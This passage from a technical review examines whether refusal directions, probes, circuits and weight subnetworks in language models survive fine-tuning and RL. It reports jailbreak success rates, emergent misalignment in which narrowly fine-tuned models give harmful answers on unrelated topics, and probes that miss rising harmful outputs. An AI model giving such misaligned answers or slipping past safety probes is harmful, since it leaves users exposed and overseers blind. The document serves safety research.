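There is some reason to suspect a mismatch, because other RL checkpoints have hardly changed from their base models. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos examined four models trained with RL alone, from the same bases as the distilled models. For a given prompt, the average cosine between the activations before and after RL was at least 0.9998. The safety direction had a cosine of at least 0.999 with the original, and the old probe's AUC changed by no more than 0.002. In Nabi's comparison, the activations had an average cosine of only 0.49 at the last layer. Distillation on 800,000 examples had changed them much less, with cosines of 0.79 to 0.96.

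There are other possible explanations besides a mismatch. How much RL changes a model depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the strength of the KL penalty. Differences in these settings may also explain why CKA stayed so much higher in the RL runs of Runwal and colleagues than in those of Yin and colleagues. A smaller model may also have to change more to learn the same task. Finally, Nabi recorded activations at the last token of a formatted prompt, while Tsatsos averaged them over the last eight tokens of plain text.

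The four stable checkpoints are evidence against treating a rotation of 63 degrees as a normal effect of RL, but they don't show that RL generally preserves directions. Tsatsos left them out of the main study because a model that has barely changed can't be used to test whether a probe survives change. Repeating Nabi's comparison with both releases of Qwen3-0.6B would take little compute and would test the simplest explanation.

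### How the refusal direction drifts

The refusal direction is the most important case for alignment. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked it while fine-tuning chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B with LoRA adapters for ten epochs. The training data contained 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 general dialogues, none chosen to make the models less safe. At several checkpoints, they recomputed the direction as the difference between mean activations on malicious and benign instructions, then measured its cosine similarity to the original.

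The refusal direction drifted in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch and only slightly in the last five. Du and colleagues suggest that the high loss at the start of training causes large updates, which would explain the timing. In the Llama models the drift tended to increase with depth, while in Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers but also large in the deeper ones.

To limit the drift, they added a penalty to the training loss. Their method, ProCon, minimises

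ordinary loss + α · Σ |r·xₜ − r·x₀|

where r is the original refusal direction in a layer, x₀ is the activation at an answer token before fine-tuning, and xₜ is the activation at the same token now. The sum covers every layer and every answer token in the training data. If a token's projection onto r was 3 before fine-tuning and is 5 now, it adds 2α to the loss.

The penalty limits movement along r but not movement at right angles to it, so it doesn't directly stop the refusal direction from rotating. Harmful and harmless requests could move apart along a new direction while every projection onto r stayed the same, and the difference in means would then turn towards that new direction. The researchers still found that models trained with ProCon ended up with refusal directions closer to the original.

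A weak penalty, with α at 0.1 or 0.2, made the models safer and generally preserved their gains on the new task. Raising α to 1 or 2 made them safer still but reduced those gains. Because most of the drift happens early, Du and colleagues then tried applying the strong penalty only in an initial stage, before ordinary fine-tuning. The initial stage took about four epochs for the Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2.

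Each cell in the table shows the average attack success rate, then the accuracy on 500 reasoning problems. The attacks include plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. An attack counts as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of harmless phrases, such as typical refusals.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% / 41.6% | 5.7% / 73.6% | 18.9% / 63.4% |
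| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% / 66.0% | 71.3% / 76.6% | 69.1% / 75.0% |
| Weak penalty throughout | 28.8% / 66.2% | 62.7% / 76.4% | 36.3% / 74.8% |
| Strong penalty early | 20.5% / 66.4% | 37.9% / 77.0% | 33.5% / 75.6% |
| Strong penalty early, plus safety data | 12.9% / 67.0% | 9.2% / 76.2% | 17.6% / 76.0% |

The early schedule kept all three models safer than the weak penalty did, without reducing accuracy. Keeping a very light penalty after the initial stage did not reliably improve results further. When Llama-2's training data included 100 harmful examples, the early schedule lowered the attack success rate to 39.8%, from 67.1% with ordinary fine-tuning.

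In the last row, the training data also includes 1,000 safety examples. Du and colleagues expected these to strengthen the penalty, because ordinary training data contains almost entirely benign requests and so constrains projections only on the benign side. But safety examples also directly teach the model to refuse. On Llama-2, adding them without the penalty reduced the attack success rate from 61.2% to 35.3%.

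### Does drift cause the loss of safety?

Du and colleagues identify drift as one of the main causes of the loss of safety. Their evidence is stronger than a correlation because they intervened on training with a penalty and saw both drift and successful attacks fall in three models. But the penalty restricts activations at every layer and every answer token, so it could preserve refusals by limiting how much the model changes overall, not just by reducing drift. They don't report a test with an equally strong penalty along random directions, which would show how much of the benefit depends on the refusal direction.

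A shift in activations along the original direction r is also different from a rotation of r. Arditi and colleagues greatly reduced refusals by removing the component of the activations along r, without training the model. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect by moving activations towards the compliant side of r. ProCon penalises that movement, so it might protect refusals by preventing the shift, with less rotation as a side effect.

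Other methods can preserve safety without anchoring a direction. SWAT, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, concentrates early training on parts of the model whose changes do little damage to safety. In the same tests, it reduced the attack success rate to 27.8% on Llama-2 and 31.4% on Llama-3. It did better than the early penalty on Llama-3 but much worse on Qwen2, at 55.9%. SWAT might also reduce drift indirectly, so these results don't refute the explanation, but they show that safety results alone can't confirm it.

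A more direct test would start with a fine-tuned model that has lost some of its refusals. If resetting its activations' projections onto r to their original values restored the refusals, the shift along r would be at least part of the cause. If that failed but adding the recomputed direction restored them, the rotation would matter, because the model would be responding to the new direction instead of the old one.

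### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A difference in means between harmful and harmless requests may track whether the model recognises harm rather than whether it decides to refuse. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used separate probes for recognising harm and deciding to refuse. They fine-tuned chat versions of Qwen2.5 on 10,000 harmless worked solutions to maths, code and general reasoning problems. On 300 harmful prompts, the share of harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

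The recognition probe separated those harmful prompts from 300 harmless ones with an accuracy of 0.98 in both models before fine-tuning, and about the same afterwards. The decision probe used only the harmful prompts and predicted whether the model would refuse or comply. Before fine-tuning, it did better in some middle and deep layers than always guessing the more common outcome. After fine-tuning, even a refitted decision probe did no better than that guess at any layer.

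So the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but their usual encoding of the decision to refuse was disrupted. This is a serious problem for anyone who monitors fine-tuning with a probe for harmful requests, because the probe's output would not change while the rate of harmful answers doubled.

The evidence about the decision is weaker than that about recognition. The original 3-billion-parameter model refused about 274 of the 300 prompts, so always guessing "refuse" was right 91% of the time. At the first layer where the decision probe beat guessing, it scored 92.3% against 91.7%, a difference of about two prompts. AUC would have been a more sensitive measure, because a probe can't raise its AUC by always predicting the common outcome.

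The fine-tuned models may also make the decision later, while writing the answer. Both probes read the last token of the prompt. After fine-tuning, the smaller model began 46% of its answers with reasoning, and the larger one 60%. About 40% of those answers were harmful, compared with 2% and 4% of the rest. In two-thirds of the harmful ones, the reasoning mentioned safety or ethics. If a model decides how to respond while it reasons, it might not encode the decision at the end of the prompt, even if a probe could read it a few hundred tokens later.

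The disruption didn't occur in every model. In a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, the same kind of fine-tuning didn't increase harmful answers, and the decision probe's peak performance rose slightly, from 95% to 97%. That model almost never began its answers to the harmful prompts with reasoning. Fine-tuning also didn't increase harmful answers in two other small models, from the Gemma and Ministral families.

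Zhu and colleagues also tried to protect the decision by anchoring a direction. They paired each of 520 harmful prompts with a refusal and a compliant answer, then averaged the difference in activations between the two. Because both answers follow the same prompt, the resulting direction reflects the difference between refusing and complying, not whether the request is harmful. During fine-tuning, they penalised the squared shift of the activations along this fixed direction in selected layers.

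To select the layers, they compared CKA on harmful and harmless prompts. At layer 23 of the smaller model, for example, CKA was 0.82 on harmful prompts and 0.92 on harmless ones. The representation of harmful prompts had changed more than twice as much, measured as the distance from 1. This use of CKA is more targeted than looking for the layers that change most overall.

In the larger model, penalising five layers reduced harmful answers from 25.3% to 11.3%, slightly below the original rate. In the smaller one, penalising seven layers reduced them only from 20.3% to 18.7%. The shift had almost disappeared in those seven layers but was as large as before in the layers above them. Extending the penalty to 14 layers brought the rate back to the original 10.0%. Accuracy on a graduate-level science test was a few points lower in both models than with ordinary fine-tuning.

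Penalising only two layers of the smaller model made the average size of the shift in the next five layers 2.8 times as large. Anchoring a direction only in the layers where it was easiest to find can therefore push the change into neighbouring layers. ProCon showed a related weakness. When Du and colleagues applied its penalty only to the last layer, attacks on Llama-2 succeeded 48.3% of the time, compared with 28.8% when they applied it to every layer.

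## Whether the same circuits do the same work after fine-tuning

Probes and directions don't identify the heads and MLPs that produce or use the information in a layer. Circuit analysis looks for those components. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together account for most of a model's performance on a task, and researchers test one by disabling everything outside it:

faithfulness = performance of the circuit alone / performance of the whole model

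If a circuit found before fine-tuning still has a faithfulness near 1 afterwards, the same components can still do the task together. But one head could have taken over another's role, because faithfulness measures the circuit as a whole.

### Earlier evidence that circuits persist

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared how Llama-7B, a 2023 Meta model, and three fine-tuned versions of it keep track of objects. Each prompt states what is in each of seven boxes, such as an apple in box F, and ends with "Box F contains the". Of the fine-tuned versions, Vicuna-7B was trained on people's conversations with a chatbot, Goat-7B on arithmetic with LoRA, and FLoat-7B on the same arithmetic with all its weights free to change.

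They found the circuit in the original model using path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces only what one component passes to another. They started with the heads that most directly affect the answer, worked backwards, and dropped heads that contributed little. This left 72 heads in four groups. Structure-reader heads gather information where the prompt first mentions the box. Position-detector heads find the right object's position in the text, position-transmitter heads carry that position to the end of the prompt, and value-fetcher heads copy the object from that position.

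They then tested the same 72 heads in all four models by replacing each remaining head's output with its average, while keeping all the MLPs active. Random guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

| | Llama-7B | Vicuna-7B | Goat-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, whole model | 66% | 67% | 82% | 82% |
| Accuracy, original circuit | 66% | 65% | 73% | 72% |
| Accuracy, random circuits of the same size | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
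| Faithfulness | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The original circuit clearly still worked in every model, but a faithfulness of 0.89 overstates how complete it was, because most of that score reflects what Llama-7B could already do. Arithmetic training raised Goat's accuracy by 16 points, and the original circuit accounted for only 7 of those points. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found ones with 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original 72.

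The groups also kept their functions. The researchers replaced each group's output with its output from another prompt, chosen so that the model's answer would show what information the group carried. If a group carries the object's position, for example, the model should name whatever occupies that position in the other prompt. Each group passed on the same kind of information in all four models, and the added heads in Goat and FLoat had the same functions as the groups they joined.

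To locate the improvement, the researchers patched activations from Goat into Llama-7B. They ran both models on the same prompt and replaced the outputs of one group of heads in Llama with Goat's. Patching the value fetchers raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level, and patching the position transmitters gave a substantial part of the gain. The value fetchers come last, so their output already includes any improvement from earlier heads. The experiment therefore shows where the better information appears, not which weights improved. It also shows that the two models encode this information compatibly, because Llama could not have used Goat's activations if fine-tuning had rotated them far.

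This is strong evidence for one task in one family of models. But only Vicuna's training resembled alignment fine-tuning, and that training barely changed how well the model did the task. Because all the MLPs stayed active, the experiment also can't show whether the model used the same neurons within them after fine-tuning.

### A wrapper around an old skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small artificial models. They compiled a known program directly into the weights of some transformers and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar, so they knew what the models could do before fine-tuning, which nobody knows in full for a large language model.

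In one experiment, a model could count how often one letter occurs in a string, and fine-tuning taught it to count another. Suppose it starts out counting a's, and every fine-tuning string has exactly three more b's than a's. The model doesn't need to learn to count b's. If f(x) is the number of a's, it can output

g(f(x)) = f(x) + 3

which is right for every training example and wrong for most other strings. Jain and colleagues call the added function g a wrapper. They could often trace it to a few neurons or layers in the second half of the model. After they pruned a few weights or neurons, the model went back to using its original skill. Without any pruning, a linear probe could still read the original answer from the activations, and a few steps of further training on the old data were enough to revive it.

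An old skill can therefore survive fine-tuning while its effect on behaviour changes. The components that count a's still count them, but later layers now process the count differently.

Jain and colleagues therefore warn that if refusal training adds a wrapper around an ability to answer harmful questions, fine-tuning on an unrelated task could remove the wrapper and bring back the harmful answers. They supported their findings with a language model trained on simple children's stories, but not with a chat model. They limited their claims to fine-tuning with small learning rates, often ten to a thousand times lower than in pretraining.

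### Tasks the base model does badly

Llama-7B was already fairly good at tracking objects, and the artificial models usually had a relevant skill to reuse. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) objected that fine-tuning is more often meant to teach a model something it does badly. The study therefore used maths tasks on which Pythia-1.4B started with low accuracy. Full fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 18.3% to 79.2% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 15.7% to 91.5% on continuing number sequences.

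They looked for circuits at the start and at ten later checkpoints. They scored every connection between components with a more accurate form of attribution patching and kept the top 5%. Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces what the model does, including its mistakes. It was generally above 80%, even at the start, when the model got most answers wrong.

The researchers measured how quickly the circuit changed with

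change rate = average over checkpoints of (number that enter or leave the circuit) / (number in the first circuit)

and calculated it separately for components and connections. Connections changed two to three times as fast as components in the three tasks they highlight. New components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, connections changed mostly in the middle ones, and the early layers changed little. Full fine-tuning and LoRA gave the same pattern, as did two larger models, with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. The larger of the two had the highest change rates.

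Part of this difference comes from how the researchers counted. A component stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its connections does. Suppose each head has six connections, and each connection has an independent 50% chance of dropping out before the next checkpoint. A head leaves only if all six drop out, which has a probability of 1 in 64. On average, half the connections would disappear but under 2% of the heads would. A low change rate for components is therefore weak evidence that their roles stayed the same.

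A head can even keep all its connections and reverse its role. Suppose a head that responds to the word "explosive" feeds two later MLPs. It raises the refusal score by 0.5 through the first and lowers the score by 0.1 through the second, for a net effect of +0.4. If fine-tuning shrinks the increase to 0.1 and grows the decrease to 0.5, the net effect becomes −0.4. Wang and colleagues score connections by the absolute size of their effect, so the circuit could look identical before and after fine-tuning. A developer who had frozen the head to protect refusals would then be preserving a head that makes refusal less likely.

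The change rates also need a noise floor, because a circuit search can find different circuits in the same model. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) includes 330 circuits found in an unchanged GPT-2 Small with different search settings. The most common connection appeared in 91.5% of the circuits, but the 26th most common appeared in 55%. The noise floor for Wang and colleagues' change rates should be lower, since they used one method throughout. They tested how much their circuits changed when they altered the data, but didn't compare that with the changes between checkpoints.

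Noise is unlikely to explain all the early changes, because the number of changes fell steadily during training, and noise alone should produce about as many late as early. The layers that changed also seem to matter for learning. When the researchers gave larger LoRA adapters to the five layers whose connections had changed most, the model reached 82.7% on addition and subtraction up to 300, compared with 77.5% when they gave them to five random layers.

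### One layer in a small chat model

None of the experiments above directly examined training on human preferences. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Chaudhury copied activations from the tuned model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much more strongly the base model then favoured the preferred answer. Activations from the middle of the network, around layer 8 of 16, had the largest effect, and those from the early and late layers had little.

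This is weak evidence that alignment is located in one place. It covers only one pair of models, and Chaudhury says in a figure that the tuned model was trained with DPO but in the text that it was trained with supervised fine-tuning. A regression meant to confirm the finding also selected only layer 8, but with a negative coefficient, so larger differences between the models at that layer were associated with smaller gains.

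The weak effect of the late layers is also odd. Patching the whole residual stream at the last layer should give the base model almost all of the tuned model's preference. If it had little effect, either the tuned model's preference for the better answers was barely stronger than the base model's, or the patch covered less than the whole stream. Either way, the experiment can't show whether layer 8 kept its role, because it didn't measure what the layer did in the base model.

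### Refusal circuits under three kinds of training

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, examined refusals in larger models. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method that, unlike DPO, needs no frozen copy of the model. They then patched the MLPs and the highest-scoring attention heads in the most influential layers, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In the table, components with positive effects promote refusal, and those with negative effects suppress it.

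| | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | head 25 of layer 30 dominates (−0.33) | MLP of layer 31 dominates (+0.90) | effects spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | all components promote refusal to a similar degree | MLP of layer 39 suppresses it (−0.44) | all components promote refusal to a similar degree |
| Qwen3-8B | MLPs in the top layers promote refusal | MLP of layer 31 suppresses it (−0.36) | MLP of layer 32 promotes it most (+0.48) |

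Nguyen and colleagues compare component effects across the trained models but don't report them for the base models. Their results still bear on whether roles persist, because all three versions of a model started from the same weights. A component that kept its original effect through every kind of training would have the same effect in all three. In Gemma, the MLP of layer 39 promoted refusal after SFT and suppressed it after SFT with reasoning, so at least one kind of training must have changed its role.

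The reliability of the finer differences depends on the model. The researchers resampled the prompts to check how stable the ranking of components was. In Gemma, the rank correlation was 0.93 after SFT with reasoning but only 0.45 after SFT and 0.39 after ORPO. When all components have similar effects, small errors can reorder them, so a changed ranking would then mean little. In Qwen, the correlations were between 0.79 and 0.90 for all three methods. The effects of the top components were distinguishable from zero throughout, so the reversal in Gemma is better supported than the rankings.

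The cause of the differences is less clear. The researchers describe the training data as matched, but the two SFT versions used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset. Differences between ORPO and SFT could therefore come from the data as well as the method. The comparison between the two kinds of SFT is less affected by this problem, but a model that reasons first may not decide whether to refuse until later in its answer, and patching at the start would miss that decision.

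Patching also didn't identify the best layers to modify. When the researchers added the refusal direction to the reasoning version of Gemma, the share of successful attacks fell by 18.8 percentage points if they used the layers where the direction was largest, but by only 5.8 points if they used the layers with the largest effects under patching. So even an up-to-date list of causally important layers may not be a good guide to which layers to modify.

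### Circuit damage under RL and SFT

RL left CKA almost unchanged in Runwal and colleagues' experiments. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* that RL also damages circuits less than SFT does. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then trained the resulting model further with a variant of GRPO.

The researchers searched each model for a small set of heads that could switch its answer. Copying those heads' outputs from a run on an altered question, such as one with a different molecule, had to make the model give the altered question's answer. The resulting circuits contained 297 of the original model's 576 heads, about 265 heads in the SFT model and 296 in the RL model. The SFT circuit included 52% of the heads in the original circuit, and the RL circuit included 68%.

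Both figures look different beside what chance would produce. The circuits are so large that a random set of 265 heads would include 46% of the original ones, and a random set of 296 would include 51%. SFT was therefore only 6 points above chance and RL about 17. On a scale from chance to perfect agreement, that is

(0.52 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.11 for SFT

(0.68 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.35 for RL

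The results of Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that SFT replaced almost all of the circuit and RL replaced most of it, but they don't report repeating the search on the unchanged model. If two searches of that model overlapped by only 70%, the RL result would be close to no change. SFT would probably still show more change than RL, but without that check we can't tell how much either one changed the circuit.

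RL's advantage doesn't seem to come simply from learning less. When the researchers compared models with similar accuracy on the science questions, RL kept 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit at the highest accuracy level. In a separate analysis over two epochs, retention fell from 63.5% to 59.0% under SFT but rose from 69.8% to 72.5% under RL. The researchers suggest that RL can restore parts of a circuit. But that analysis starts both methods at 100% retention, which is hard to reconcile with an RL run that begins from the SFT model.

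The RL model's output probabilities had also moved further from the original's than the SFT model's had. This counts against using output probabilities to judge how stable the internals are, as DiRL does to justify never updating its direction. There was no sign that the heads most important to the original model changed more or less than others during training. The correlation between a head's importance and its later change was −0.13 for SFT and 0.02 for RL.

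The researchers link RL's better retention of circuits to its better retention of older skills, such as common-sense reasoning. But they identified the circuits with chemistry questions, so they measured only whether the heads used for that new task stayed the same, not whether the heads behind the older skills did. The same heads can also change in activity. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* reports that RL makes activations in a model's circuits stronger and more varied.

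### Harmful advice and a shared set of heads

Fine-tuning can also undo alignment. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to misbehave on unrelated topics. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

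For each fine-tuned model, they found the direction in layer 23 that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. They then copied one attention head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this turned the activations towards that direction. This ranks the heads by how much fine-tuning changed their contribution to misalignment.

Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. All the top-five heads came from layers 17 to 22, which contain 96 heads. Three random lists of five from those 96 would share about 0.01 heads on average, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the overlap.

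Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the heads cause misalignment by restoring the original model's outputs for all five top heads while each copy wrote its answers. The table shows the share of answers that a judge model rated as misaligned but coherent.

| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five top heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
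| Five random heads from the same layers restored | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The heads explain most of the misalignment in two of the copies and less than half in the medical one. They are also partly interchangeable between copies. Moving the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another restored 59% to 119% of those heads' own effect on how strongly the receiving model favoured misaligned answers.

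Fine-tuning gave the same heads a similar new role in all three runs, though each run used different data. The starting model seems to influence where the change happens, which would make it easier to predict which heads to watch. But the runs weren't fully independent, because all three began from the same weights and used the same pairs of answers, written by the medical copy, to find the direction. The generation test also used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

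### Does it depend on what the model could already do?

The evidence may be mixed because roles persist when the base model can already do the task and shift when it has to learn something new. Llama-7B could already track objects before fine-tuning, and its circuit for doing so remained in place. Pythia was bad at maths before fine-tuning, and its connections changed a lot.

That contrast is weaker than it looks because the two experiments measured different things. Prakash and colleagues tracked heads and the information they carried, but didn't compare individual connections before and after training. Wang and colleagues found that components changed much less than connections did, so the two studies broadly agree on components. A fair test would apply the same method to tasks that differ mainly in how well the model performs before fine-tuning. Addition and subtraction would suit this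 test, since Pythia's initial accuracy was 46.9% with numbers up to 100 but only 9.9% with numbers up to 500. If the explanation is right, the change rate should rise as the numbers get larger.

The refusal circuits mildly support the idea that a model's starting ability affects whether its components keep their roles. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 33% of the prompts in one set of attacks, compared with 66% for Llama and 72% for Gemma. Qwen was also the only model in which MLPs dominated after all three kinds of training. But three models are too few to separate starting ability from architecture, and even in Qwen an important MLP suppressed refusal after SFT with reasoning.

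Starting ability doesn't explain everything, because the kind of training also matters. Rojas Nunez and colleagues applied SFT and RL to the same starting model with the same science questions, but the resulting circuits overlapped with the original to different degrees. In Gemma, two kinds of SFT gave the same MLP opposite effects. A model can also learn a new behaviour without new components, as the shared heads in the misaligned models show.

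The initial measurement is more reliable for methods that protect refusals in an aligned chat model, such as SPPFT, because the model already refuses when the measurement is made. The wrapper problem that Jain and colleagues identified still applies to these methods. CAST and NeST teach refusal itself. For them, the initial measurement may still identify useful places to train, but it is a poorer guide to what those heads and neurons will do after training.

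## Whether the same neurons and weights stay important

Circuit studies mostly follow attention heads, but NeST and the methods that freeze safety-critical units depend on smaller parts, down to single neurons and weights. Researchers call a set of such parts a subnetwork. By a stable subnetwork, they can mean either that training keeps changing the same weights or that a function keeps depending on the same units. Neither claim implies the other. A neuron crucial for refusals may need no adjustment during fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can change millions of weights that have no effect on refusals.

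### Lottery tickets

In 2019, Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork, a "winning ticket", that can match the whole network's performance when trained alone. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the rest to their original random values and trained again. Later work on "early-bird tickets" found that in image classifiers, the list of weights to keep (the pruning mask) settles early in training.

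These results come from networks trained from scratch, and a weight's size is a poor guide to what it does. But the results made it reasonable to ask whether fine-tuning also works through a small, stable part of a network.

### The weights that reinforcement learning changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after RL, a term they use for seven algorithms including DPO. RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6–15% for SFT.

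Almost every weight matrix had a similar share of the changed weights, though the normalisation layers hardly changed. The changes to a matrix had nearly full rank, so a LoRA adapter could not reproduce them exactly.

To test whether RL changes the same weights each time, the researchers compared pairs of runs from the same starting model. Each cell in the table's middle column gives the share of the first run's changed weights that the second run also changed, then the share of the second run's changed weights that the first also changed. The two figures differ when one run changed more weights than the other.

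| What differed between the runs | Overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% / 60.6% | 36.7% / 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7% / 67.1% | 14.6% / 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% / 33.2% | 23.0% / 12.9% |

All the overlaps are well above chance. For the two seeds, the position between chance and complete overlap is

(0.605 − 0.367) / (1 − 0.367) = 0.38

The same calculation, allowing for the different sizes of the sets, gives 0.48 for different data and 0.47 when everything differed. The comparison between seeds is a baseline for random variation, and changing the data or the algorithm caused no more disagreement than changing the seed. Which weights change therefore seems to depend largely on the starting model. This could be because of what those weights do, or simply because of their size.

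Mukherjee and colleagues also trained only the weights that had changed in a full run, with all the others frozen. The resulting model performed at least as well as the fully trained one. With PRIME, an RL method that rewards individual reasoning steps, 90.5% of the weights had the same values in both models. But that figure includes the frozen weights, which match automatically because neither run changed them. The published PRIME model differs from its starting point in 23% of its weights. If a similar share was trained in this experiment, about two-fifths of the trained weights ended up with different values in the two models.

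All the weights matched when the researchers allowed differences of up to 0.0001. But at a learning rate of 0.000001, which is common in RL, a weight would need about 100 steps in the same direction to move that far. The match means little unless we know how many of the original model's weights would also have been within 0.0001.

### Rounding and the learning rate

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, or bf16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant digits. Near 0.01, representable values are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding can erase a smaller change.

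In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models from three families on maths problems with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed exactly the same. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports the same pattern over 800 steps.

The explanation is simple arithmetic. The Adam optimiser typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, which was 0.000003 in these runs. To change the stored value of a weight w, an update has to exceed roughly |w|/256. For a weight of 0.01, this is

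0.01 / 256 ≈ 0.00004

or about 13 steps in the same direction. Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates can accumulate until they change the bf16 value. The share of changed weights therefore grows during training, as *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found.

Two experiments support this explanation. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their RL training in 32-bit precision and got identical performance, but almost no weights stayed unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, raised the learning rate instead, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

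The learning rate may also explain much of the contrast between RL and SFT. Miahi and Belilovsky found that rates above about 0.000005 made RL unstable, while SFT usually runs at higher rates. Mukherjee and colleagues instead proposed that training changes few weights when the training answers resemble what the model would already write. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged in one case, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. But several of these models were published checkpoints, and their training settings weren't always available.

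Familiar data could make the updates small if the gradients kept changing sign from one batch to the next, so that the updates cancelled out. Small gradients alone wouldn't be enough, because Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size. Separating the effect of familiar data from that of the learning rate would require training on familiar and unfamiliar data at the same rate.

The counts also depend on the definition of "unchanged". Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues object that this fixed tolerance misses changes to small weights, because bf16 values are closer together at smaller magnitudes. Near 0.0005 the gap is about 0.000004, so a weight can move by two representable values and still count as unchanged. They recounted with a tolerance proportional to the size of the weight and found that RL left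 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. RL still changed fewer weights than SFT, but it changed up to 64% of them in some models, which is hard to call a small subnetwork.

### A count of 98%

By contrast, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *How and Why LLMs Generalize* that about 97.8% of Qwen3-14B's parameters had changed in all three versions they tested, one trained by RL and two by SFT. The total size of the changes was also nearly the same across the three, between 29,034 and 29,462 in their units.

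This result is hard to accept as evidence about RL. The RL run used a learning rate of 0.000001 for 140 steps. The SFT runs used a rate 50 times higher for about as many steps, so Adam should have moved their weights much further. Zhu and colleagues found that only 31.7% of the weights had changed in what appears to be the same RL checkpoint. The parameter count is also odd, because 1.44 billion changed parameters can't be 97.8% of a model with about 14 billion.

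One possible explanation is that the researchers compared all three models with a different version of Qwen3-14B from the one used to start training. The differences between the two versions would then dominate all three comparisons and make them look alike. Nabi's comparison of Qwen3-0.6B may have had the same problem. A recount from the correct starting checkpoint would settle the question. Until then, the 98% figure is weak evidence against sparse changes in bf16 weights. The 32-bit experiment is much better evidence that the sparsity comes from rounding.

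### Where the visible changes fall

Rounding explains why many weights appear unchanged, but Zhu and colleagues argue that it can't be the full explanation, because the training software accumulates updates in 32-bit precision. They think the pretrained model's structure also steers updates towards particular parts of the weight matrices. They compared five RL models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined most closely, the sets of changed weights had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed bands along rows or columns of the matrices, and the bands stayed in place as training continued.

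The changes also tended to miss the principal weights, the largest entries in a low-rank version of each matrix. Earlier work had found that disturbing these weights sharply damages a model's reasoning. This suggests that RL leaves alone many of the weights that matter most, so it would be misleading to treat the changed weights as the ones a skill depends on.

But principal weights are often large, and large weights need larger updates before their bf16 values change. Some of the apparent avoidance of principal weights may therefore be due to rounding again. Consistent with this, the changes overlapped with small weights more than expected by chance, and their overlap with principal weights fell further when the researchers excluded principal weights that were also small.

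A separate experiment supports the idea that updates follow the model's structure. Training only the small and non-principal weights, about 70% of the parameters, closely reproduced full RL training. Training only the principal half of the weights worked worst of the options tested.

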